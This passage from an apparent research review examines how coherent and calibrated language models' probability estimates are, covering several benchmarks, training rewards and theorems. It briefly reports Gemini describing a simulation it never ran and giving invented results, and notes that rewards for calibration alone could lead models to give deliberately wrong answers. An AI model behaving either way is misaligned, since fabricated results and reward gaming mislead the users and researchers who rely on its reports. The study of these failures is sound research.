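The first task, a game of 20 Questions about animals, measured how consistent a model's answers were with each other. The researchers asked the model how well each candidate animal fitted all the clues so far and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Separately, they asked how likely each animal was to produce each individual answer and combined those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the candidates are a sea otter and a platypus, and the model gives two clues probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the otter, but 0.9 and 0.1 for the platypus. The products are 0.72 and 0.09, so the otter should get 0.72/(0.72 + 0.09), or about 0.89. If the model's overall judgment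 gives the otter 0.75, the two sets of answers conflict.

The second task, ProteinWorld, measured accuracy. The researchers invented eight classes of protein and told the model the exact distributions of their attributes and of the experimental results. The model then received some results and had to state the probability of each class. In the simple version, the correct answer follows directly from a formula.

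Without reasoning, all the models drifted far from the Bayesian answer on both tasks after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the correct animal or protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments.

Reasoning greatly reduced the errors on both tasks. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, the models came close to the exact answer however many results they received. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. One ProteinWorld example starts with four equally probable proteins. A measurement of −1.47 is about 29 times as likely for the first protein as for the third, and it practically rules out the other two. The correct probabilities are therefore 0.967 for the first and 0.033 for the third. Without reasoning, Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357, odds of less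 than 2 to 1, but with reasoning it gave exactly the correct probabilities. After reaching a correct answer, the model typically used thousands of tokens to recheck it, which may help explain why longer reasoning does not reliably improve coherence.

The ProteinWorld result is cleaner evidence than the 20 Questions result. In 20 Questions, the researchers used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it, so some of the improvement may come from the change in method.

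In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in ways that make an exact formula impossible, but a computer can estimate the answer by simulation. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The table gives its probabilities in one example with four proteins.

| Source of the probabilities | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
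|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian answer | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Gemini, reasoning only | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Gemini, reasoning but told not to simulate | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini, reasoning and code | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as the method needed. It could not run a simulation, but it described running one and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it replaced some distributions with their averages and wrongly ruled out two proteins. With code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples, and the remaining differences are small enough to be sampling error.

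All four rows satisfy additivity, because the probabilities in each sum to 1. The probabilities from the invented simulation therefore pass this test of coherence but are still badly wrong. Code helped Gemini apply Bayes' rule to the evidence, which is harder than giving probabilities that sum to 1.

### Minimal and high effort

Yamin and colleagues compared GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort on problems where no formula gives the answer. They also tested DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

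The coherence test applies the total-probability rule to a fact about the patient omitted from the prompt. For example, if the direct answer is 0.20 but the answers about that fact imply 0.26, the error is 0.06, or 30% of the direct answer.

The models were typically much less consistent than a standard statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and none was consistently the best. High effort therefore gave GPT-5 no clear advantage across the four tasks. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to directly testing whether effort affects coherence, but it covers only one model, with the same training at both settings.

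Yamin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5's decisions contained information about the patient that its stated probabilities did not. In separate prompts, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability captures all the relevant information, knowing the decision as well should not help predict whether the patient has the condition. The table shows how much extra information the decisions contained, with 95% intervals in brackets. Zero is ideal.

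| Task | Minimal effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145 (0.112 to 0.179) | 0.075 (0.042 to 0.109) |
| Crying | 0.223 (0.187 to 0.259) | 0.190 (0.139 to 0.241) |
| Fever | 0.145 (0.113 to 0.177) | 0.094 (0.056 to 0.132) |
| Diabetes | 0.019 (0.013 to 0.026) | 0.046 (0.018 to 0.074) |

High effort reduced the extra information on three tasks, but the intervals are clearly separate only on the heart disease task. Reasoning may therefore bring a model's decisions closer to its stated probabilities without making those probabilities more coherent with each other.

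### Predictable drift during reasoning

A forecaster who expects their own probability to move in a particular direction is open to a Dutch book. Mathematicians call a sequence without such predictable movement a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' beliefs change predictably while they reason. The questions asked about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate language model read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at the start and the end. He and colleagues then fitted a line:

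change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If beliefs that start at 0.8 rise to 0.86 on average, and beliefs that start at 0.2 fall to 0.14, the score is (0.06 + 0.06)/0.6 = 0.2. A positive score means that reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it across models, subjects and instructions, including when the prompt encouraged critical thinking. GPT-4o and forecasting questions were among the most affected.

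Random errors in the judge's first estimate can't by themselves explain positive scores, because an estimate that starts too high will tend to fall, which pushes the slope below zero. A systematic error could explain them. If a model uses cautious language at first and firm language only at the end, the judge's estimates would rise in confidence even if the model's probability never changed.

A positive score can also come from poor calibration. A reasoner might give 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time. When it finds conclusive evidence, it moves to 1 or 0, as Bayes' rule requires. On average, the first group rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.2, so the score is strongly positive although every update is correct. The martingale rule concerns the belief changes the reasoner itself expects, while the score measures the changes that occur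 across real questions, and the two are guaranteed to agree only if the starting beliefs are calibrated. The score also misses some incoherence. For example, reasoning that raised every belief by 0.05 would leave the slope at zero.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used token probabilities, so they didn't need a judge. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. The average probability of each option shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given in separate calls reduced the early shift.

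The early shift violates the martingale rule, since the model learned nothing new about the question. But Kim and colleagues point out that the later stability of the averages does not prove the model has become coherent. The averages could stay constant while individual sequences still moved predictably. The result also concerns repeated answers, so it does not show how beliefs change during a chain of reasoning.

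### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, on a fixed set of events, changing only the prompt. They gave it a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. In the main version, they asked each question in a separate session. The arbitrage profit averaged 0.0021 and exceeded 0.01 for 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date.

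| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the past returns itself, then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
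| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

The history in the prompt may explain why the main version produced so little incoherence. If a model answers each question with the share of past returns in the relevant range, its answers will be coherent because those shares add up. Listing the shares makes this easier. If the model has to calculate them by counting, it can make mistakes, and if it is asked to use its judgment, it can adjust each answer differently. A headline may also lead it to make inconsistent adjustments.

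The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". The gut feeling can't be right for every question, since the same remark accompanied both an event and its complement.

A small response to such a remark is enough for a tenfold increase. Suppose a model coherently gives two neighbouring ranges a probability of 0.35 each and their combination 0.70. If the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the two ranges rise to 0.385 each and the combination stays at 0.70. The two ranges now add up to 0.77, so a bettor can make a sure profit of about 0.023 per unit staked, around 11 times the average in the main version.

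Averaging the answers from up to five runs reduced the profit only modestly. Averaging can't increase the profit, because the average of several coherent forecasts is also coherent, but it helps only if the errors vary between runs. This model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so most of its incoherence came from consistent differences between its answers to different questions.

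The model was also less coherent about the distant future. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the figure for the next day. All these experiments use one model and one kind of event, so the size of the effects may differ for other models and events.

### Ability and habit

GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly coherent answers when asked all 14 questions at once, which shows that it can apply the rules of probability when it sees the related events together. Pairing an event with its complement also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent, which suggests that seeing several events together is not enough. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models may be able to forecast more coherently if something prompts them to reason across related events.

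On this view, incoherence is partly habit. A model given one question usually has room in its reasoning to consider the complement or a wider event, but it may use that room only for the question itself. This could explain why reasoning helps so much in ProteinWorld, where each question has a correct calculation, while longer reasoning did not help in Potash's comparison of wordings. It would also explain DeepSeek's mistake about the batteries, since the model could supply every part of the calculation but did not do it when asked for the result.

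However, a coherent list does not show that a model has coherent probabilities that single questions fail to bring out. The model could give the first few answers independently and work out the rest from them. If the questions came in a different order, or the first answers were different, it might produce an equally coherent list that conflicts with the first. Andrews and Sarkar's test measures coherence within a list, so it would not detect this conflict.

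A stronger test would pose one question per session and have the model estimate the probabilities of several related events before answering. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-4 write out the opposite of each question. This made its answers more consistent under the complement rule, but not across paraphrases or under Bayes' rule. Considering related events may therefore improve coherence only for the relations the model considers, and a user's next question could involve a different one.

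## Training for calibration or coherence directly

Ordinary reasoning training does not reward a model for stating honest probabilities or for keeping its answers to different questions consistent. Researchers have tested whether rewarding these properties directly produces them, mostly for calibration. A calibration reward needs only an answer key, while a coherence reward needs several related questions for each training example.

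### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to give an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the model's confidence. At 0.8 confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

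p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, stating 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.25, while stating 1 gives an average of 0. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.5 in both cases.

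Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect Brier score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would average 0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could lead larger models to do this. With the correctness term, the honest attempt receives a reward of 0.36 on average and the deliberate error receives 0.

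A logarithmic penalty would bring the problem back, because the honest attempt would then score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the deliberate error. Raising the reward for right answers would help on this question, but on a hard enough question the deliberate error would still score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any scoring rule that, like the Brier score, is bounded and rewards honesty.

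The table compares training on correctness alone with training on the combined reward, in that order.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% and 62.1% | 0.37 and 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% and 56.2% | 0.46 and 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% and 72.7% | 0.26 and 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% and 50.9% | 0.49 and 0.25 |

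Calibration improved greatly with little loss of accuracy, though calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was still above 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the model wrote before stating a probability. When the researchers removed that analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Adding it to the model trained on correctness alone reduced that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

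Damani and colleagues also tested a form of coherence that the reward did not target. They sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 1. On other datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

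This is some evidence that training for calibration can improve coherence, but lower confidence could produce much of the same effect. If a model gives three rival answers a probability of 0.9 each, the probabilities add up to 2.7. Lowering each to 0.4 would reduce the total to 1.2, even if the model had not learned that the answers exclude one another.

### Changes to the reward and the starting point

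Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the confidence separately. They reward the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and penalize the confidence tokens by the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the reply's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct replies in its group. If six of eight replies are correct and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a correct reply and 0.375 for an incorrect one.

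This penalty can favour overconfidence. If the model can't distinguish its right replies from its wrong ones, it should report a confidence of 0.75 each time, but the penalty is smallest at 0.875. A squared penalty with the same targets would be smallest at 0.75.

Two other groups later compared this method with Damani and colleagues' reward. All three comparisons started from Qwen3-8B and tested mathematics, but their training settings and test sets differed. Each cell gives accuracy and calibration error.

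| Tested by | Correctness only | Damani and colleagues' reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

The combined reward lowered calibration error in all three comparisons, but it reduced accuracy in two. Separate rewards avoided the accuracy loss, but in Fan and colleagues' comparison they did not improve calibration. Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward reduced accuracy most on a difficult 2024 competition, where accuracy was 32.8% instead of 40.0%.

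The combined reward may contribute to losses on hard questions. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so a model that states 0.1 gains only 0.2 by being right. GRPO's normalization cancels this factor when all replies in a group state the same confidence, so the factor can't fully explain the losses.

Wang and colleagues changed the model's confidence before reinforcement learning began. Training can reward a low probability only if the model sometimes outputs one, and Qwen3-8B rarely did. Even after training with the combined reward, its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

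To correct this, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each training question and gave each reply a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the right replies got 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of replies for each target value. The model learned the confidence targets from all of these replies, but learned the reasoning only from the right ones.

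Training this model with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on general reasoning. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. The preparation also improved calibration with four other confidence rewards, without reducing average accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a simpler preparation, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1, which improved calibration but lowered accuracy outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%.

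Fan and colleagues reserved two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculated the model's confidence as the probability of the first divided by the sum of both, instead of asking the model to write a number. A written number is sampled, so training can only score it. The ratio changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can calculate how each parameter affects the squared error and adjust that parameter accordingly. The method also gives more weight to replies whose correctness differs sharply from the model's confidence.

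In one training run, this method reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with a calibration error of 0.094, better on both measures than the other methods Fan and colleagues compared. When they trained on code and tested on mathematics, its calibration error was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for the combined reward. These errors were measured on a trained token probability, so they do not show that the model would be equally well calibrated if it wrote its confidence as a number.

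Some of the gains on unfamiliar subjects may come from making models more cautious in general. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state both q, the probability that its answer is right, and r, the probability that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the combined reward when the answer is right, and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. If both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when q is about 0.58, so the reward favours underconfidence.

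On subjects outside mathematics, Lee and Lee's method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error to 0.17, from 0.22 under the combined reward. A downward bias can improve calibration when a model is overconfident, but it would make a calibrated model underconfident. Lee and Lee also found a larger accuracy loss from the combined reward in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. Its accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% after training on correctness alone, 52.1% with the combined reward and 56.7% with their method.

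### Training against belief drift

Direct training for coherence usually targets one rule. Kim and colleagues observed that a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and they trained models to reduce this drift. The training adjusts the model's average probabilities for an earlier answer to match those for a later one, up to six answers ahead, while holding the later probabilities fixed. The model therefore learns to start with the probabilities it would otherwise settle on later.

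The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on questions from CommonsenseQA, then tested both on that benchmark and two others. Drift fell substantially on all three, which shows that the models learned to apply the trained rule to new questions. They may not have learned other rules, since a model can answer a question consistently and still give answers about its negation that conflict with those.

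The table shows accuracy and calibration error for Llama. The last two columns give results when the model was shown five of its own earlier answers before being asked again.

| Benchmark | Ordinary question | Earlier answers, no training | Earlier answers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0%, 0.107 | 78.0%, 0.197 | 77.0%, 0.067 |
| ARC | 80.5%, 0.125 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 80.5%, 0.085 |
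| TinyMMLU | 61.2%, 0.246 | 61.2%, 0.128 | 62.2%, 0.157 |

Accuracy barely changed. Compared with the untrained model given the same number of earlier answers, the trained model was better calibrated on two benchmarks but worse on TinyMMLU. When the models saw only one earlier answer, training improved calibration on CommonsenseQA and TinyMMLU but worsened it on ARC. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers estimated the untrained model's probabilities from the shares of answers in a long sequence, but used immediate token probabilities for the trained model. They conclude that reducing drift does not ensure good calibration.

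### Learning from a Bayesian's answers

Another approach is to train a model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which the user prefers.

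The Bayesian program starts with a probability for every possible set of user preferences. After each choice, it rules out the preferences under which the user would have chosen differently and rescales the rest. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the program's recommendations, and another learned from the user's choices.

The version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program on 84% of new test cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on user choices. Before fine-tuning, the model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the version trained on recommendations disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. For the version trained on user choices, the figures were 48% and 26%.

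Part of the 15-point gap may arise because the two methods have different goals. Training on user choices favours the flight most likely to be the user's favourite, while the program maximizes expected value. The two methods can recommend different flights if, for example, one flight has a 45% chance of being the favourite but is terrible when it isn't, and another has a 35% chance but is a close second when it isn't.

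Bayes' rule also requires the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds and found no significant change in agreement for either fine-tuned version. Both versions passed this check, so order sensitivity does not explain the advantage of Bayesian training.

Linear predictors recovered the program's beliefs more accurately from the internal activations of the version trained on the program's recommendations than from those of the other version. When the researchers transferred the first version's beliefs to the other, the other agreed more with the program, but still less than the first did. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it uses them.

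This is stronger evidence of learned Bayesian reasoning than agreement alone, but the model was trained to give the correct recommendation, not to make its separate answers coherent. The 84% measures accuracy against the best recommendation the evidence allows, so it does not show whether the model's probabilities for other events would obey the complement or conjunction rules.

### Correcting forecasts after the model answers

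Paleka and colleagues' imaginary market can also correct forecasts without training. The trader's final prices satisfy the rule, so they can replace the model's probabilities. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation become about 0.45 and 0.55.

The correction enforces the rule among the answers it uses, but the result can still conflict with other answers. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three wordings of the same question. Combining the first two gives about 0.55, but combining the last two gives about 0.65. Repeating the procedure can narrow the gap, but it requires asking the model more questions.

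Correcting probabilities to satisfy one rule can also make them break another. In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, suppose the model also gave "A and B" a probability of 0.48. This is below its original 0.5 for A but above the corrected 0.45, so the correction creates a conjunction error.

The correction improves the answers' total logarithmic score, and the trader's profit equals that improvement. In this example, it is about 0.01 whether or not the claim is true. However, individual forecasts can still get worse. If the claim is true, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 gives a worse forecast to someone who asked only about the claim, while lowering the negation's probability improves the other forecast by slightly more.

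### How a coherence reward could fail

Researchers could also have a model answer related questions in separate sessions and subtract from its reward any arbitrage profit its answers would allow. This remains a proposal, and the penalty would not discourage uninformative answers, which can be perfectly coherent.

In Andrews and Sarkar's stock test, a model could always give each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25, or always give the same range 1 and the others 0, and then add these up to get the probabilities of the wider events. Both strategies ignore the stock's history, but either would reduce the arbitrage profit to zero and so score better than GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts.

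The drift loss has a similar weakness, because a model that always gives the same answer with certainty has no drift. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by holding the later probabilities fixed as targets during each update. If the target is 70%, the best match is also 70%, so the update does not directly favour certainty.

Adding a Brier penalty would discourage uninformative answers when the outcomes are known. The penalty would also favour coherence on its own, if the training scored all the related questions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 would lower the total Brier penalty by 0.005, whether or not the claim is true. But the total for the original pair is 0.61 if the claim is true and 0.41 if it is false, a difference 40 times as large as the reduction from becoming coherent. A model might need many examples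 to learn from such a small reduction. A separate coherence penalty could provide the same signal without the variation caused by the outcome.

For events whose outcomes are still unknown, training could use the coherent probabilities nearest to the model's original forecasts as targets. In the earlier stock example, the targets would be about 0.411 and 0.394 for the two narrow ranges and 0.806 for the wide one. Staying close to the original forecasts would discourage the model from giving the same answers to every question, but it would also preserve most of the original error. If the wide range had a true probability of 0.6, the model would learn a coherent forecast that was still about 20 percentage points too high.

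## Separating gains in coherence from gains in accuracy

A model that becomes more accurate usually becomes more coherent, because answers that are all close to the truth must nearly agree with each other. A better coherence score after training may therefore reflect only greater accuracy. Researchers need to know how strongly the two are linked to tell whether coherence has improved independently of accuracy.

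### The dominance theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives both A and "not A" a probability of 0.6. The squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A is true. If the forecaster gives both 0.5 instead, the total is always 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The coherent pair is therefore the better forecast, even for someone who knows nothing about A.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent forecast about a finite list of events, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. They also prove that if a forecast is coherent, every other forecast has a higher total penalty in at least one outcome.

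The theorem requires a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by announcing the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Under absolute error, assigning 0.6 to both an event and its negation gives a total penalty of 1, and so does assigning 0.5 to both, so the coherent pair has no advantage. Predd and colleagues also assume that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to much weaker conditions.

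For squared error, the proof is geometric. The pair of answers is a point on a plane, and the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest coherent forecast, (0.5, 0.5), reduces this error by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whichever outcome occurs. With more events, whatever the outcome, moving to the nearest coherent forecast reduces the error by at least the squared distance moved, and no other change guarantees a larger reduction.

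Small incoherences therefore cost very little accuracy. If the forecaster had given both claims 0.51, the guaranteed saving would be only 0.0002.

The theorem does not imply that every coherent forecast is an improvement. If the forecaster keeps 0.6 for A and lowers "not A" to 0.4, the total error becomes 0.32 if A is true but 0.72 if it is false. The theorem also can't be used to rank coherent forecasts, since none of them has a lower error than another in every outcome, so a coherent forecast can still be inaccurate.

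The guarantee also covers only the total over all the answers. This may explain why Paleka and colleagues found that correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts did not reliably make them more accurate, since their accuracy test did not score the extra answers that the corrections used.

### How accuracy can pass for coherence

Incoherence is hard to see in confident answers. An error of 0.3 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 by 7.4 percentage points, but a probability of 0.95 by only about 1.2. Suppose a model's log-odds for "yes" are 0.3 too high on every question. The table shows how this affects its answers about a claim and its negation.

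| Answers without the lean | Answers with the lean | Gap from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.574 and 0.574 | 0.149 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.962 and 0.066 | 0.029 |

If the model starts out unsure about every claim, and training then makes it 95% sure of half of them, its average gap falls from 0.149 to 0.089. The model looks much more coherent, but its bias towards "yes" has not changed. In the extreme case, a model that has memorized the outcomes gives every claim a probability of 1 or 0 and is perfectly coherent.

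Measuring the gap in log-odds would remove the difference in this example, because the lean adds 0.6 to the combined log-odds in both rows. But this method works only if errors are about the same size in log-odds at every level of confidence, and the results depend on where researchers clip the probabilities. When Li and colleagues compared Jev with the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, 18.1% of Qwen's answers and 0.5% of Jev's were at the clipping limits of 0.01 and 0.99. Moving the limits to 0.05 and 0.95 reduced the difference between the two systems from 1.74 to 1.24.

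A more direct remedy is to ask only questions whose true answers are uncertain. Potash kept items only if the true probabilities of the event and of each state of the unstated fact were between 0.1 and 0.9. The event's probability also had to differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15 between those states, because otherwise an item could be too easy to pass. If a plant has a 40% chance of closing whether or not a newspaper is careful, the rule of total probability gives 40% whatever probability the model assigns to the newspaper being careful.

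Potash could apply this filter because he constructed the items and knew the true probabilities. Li and colleagues used real texts, so they had to select questions based on the systems' answers. The table shows how far, on average, the probabilities for a label and its negation are from summing to 1.

| Pairs of questions | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All 480 pairs | 0.064 | 0.293 |
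| 253 pairs where the systems gave the label similar probabilities | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| 191 pairs where both gave the label between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.332 |

The difference stays at about 0.23 in every row, so Jev's lead does not come from being more confident. Jev's average gap does shrink with confidence, from 0.142 when its probability for the label was within 0.2 of 0.5 to 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's gap barely changed between the same two groups, from 0.296 to 0.272, so no fixed correction for confidence would suit both systems.

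Selecting questions by a model's own answers is less suitable for comparing the model before and after training, because training can change the model's confidence and therefore which questions qualify. Selecting them by true probabilities keeps the set the same.

### Correlations across models

Andrews and Sarkar measured both coherence and accuracy in 15 models, using the 14 events about a stock's next daily return. The arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Models ranked similarly on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

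The difference in range does not show that the models differ more in coherence than in accuracy. The lowest possible profit is zero, but daily returns are so unpredictable that no forecaster could have a Brier score close to zero. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave every event its long-run frequency would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range.

When Andrews and Sarkar compared the models in pairs, the difference in profit was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs, but the difference in Brier score was clear for only 32. Part of the reason is that a single return decides all 14 events for a given stock and date, so luck has a large effect on the Brier score, while the profit depends only on the model's answers. Coherence may therefore be easier to measure precisely than accuracy with the same number of questions.

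The dominance theorem explains part of the correlation. The arbitrage profit equals the largest gap between a model's answers and the nearest coherent forecast. For a profit of 0.199 on 14 events, making the answers coherent would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, which is roughly a seventh of the range across models. For a profit of 0.002, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004. So incoherence can directly worsen the scores of the least coherent models, but it can't explain the differences in accuracy among the most coherent ones.

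Memorized outcomes could also strengthen the correlation. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period of August to December 2025, but several other models were trained on data collected after that period. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this may have improved those models' accuracy scores. Remembering outcomes would also have made their answers more coherent.

Paleka and colleagues asked which rules best predict accuracy. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step prompting, and excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. They used one set of questions from prediction platforms and another from news articles. The table shows how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The first figure in each pair uses the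 logarithmic market score, and the second uses the score that allows for random error.

| Rule | Prediction platforms | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| "A and B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
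| Complement | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Same answer to a paraphrase | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| A no more probable than what it implies | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| Total probability | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| "A or B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| All rules combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

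Only consistency with the conjunction rules had a correlation above 0.5 with accuracy on both sets of questions and both scores. Consistency with the complement rule correlated fairly well with accuracy on one set and slightly negatively on the other. This may be because a weak forecaster can satisfy the complement rule by staying close to 50%, but that strategy fails on rules that require multiplying probabilities.

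These figures are imprecise because they come from so few forecasters. With 15 forecasters, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.8. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level MMLU questions, and found correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets, so they may reflect more than general ability, although a single exam is a rough measure of that ability.

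### Correlations within a model

Comparing answers from the same model removes differences in general ability. Potash compared the size of each residual with the direct answer's error, measured as its distance from the true probability. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for residuals above 0.5 in log-odds as for residuals of 0.1 or less.

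Some of this correlation is arithmetic, as Potash points out. Let T be the log-odds of the true probability, A those of the direct answer and D those of the probability computed from the model's other answers. The triangle inequality gives

|A − D| ≤ |A − T| + |D − T|.

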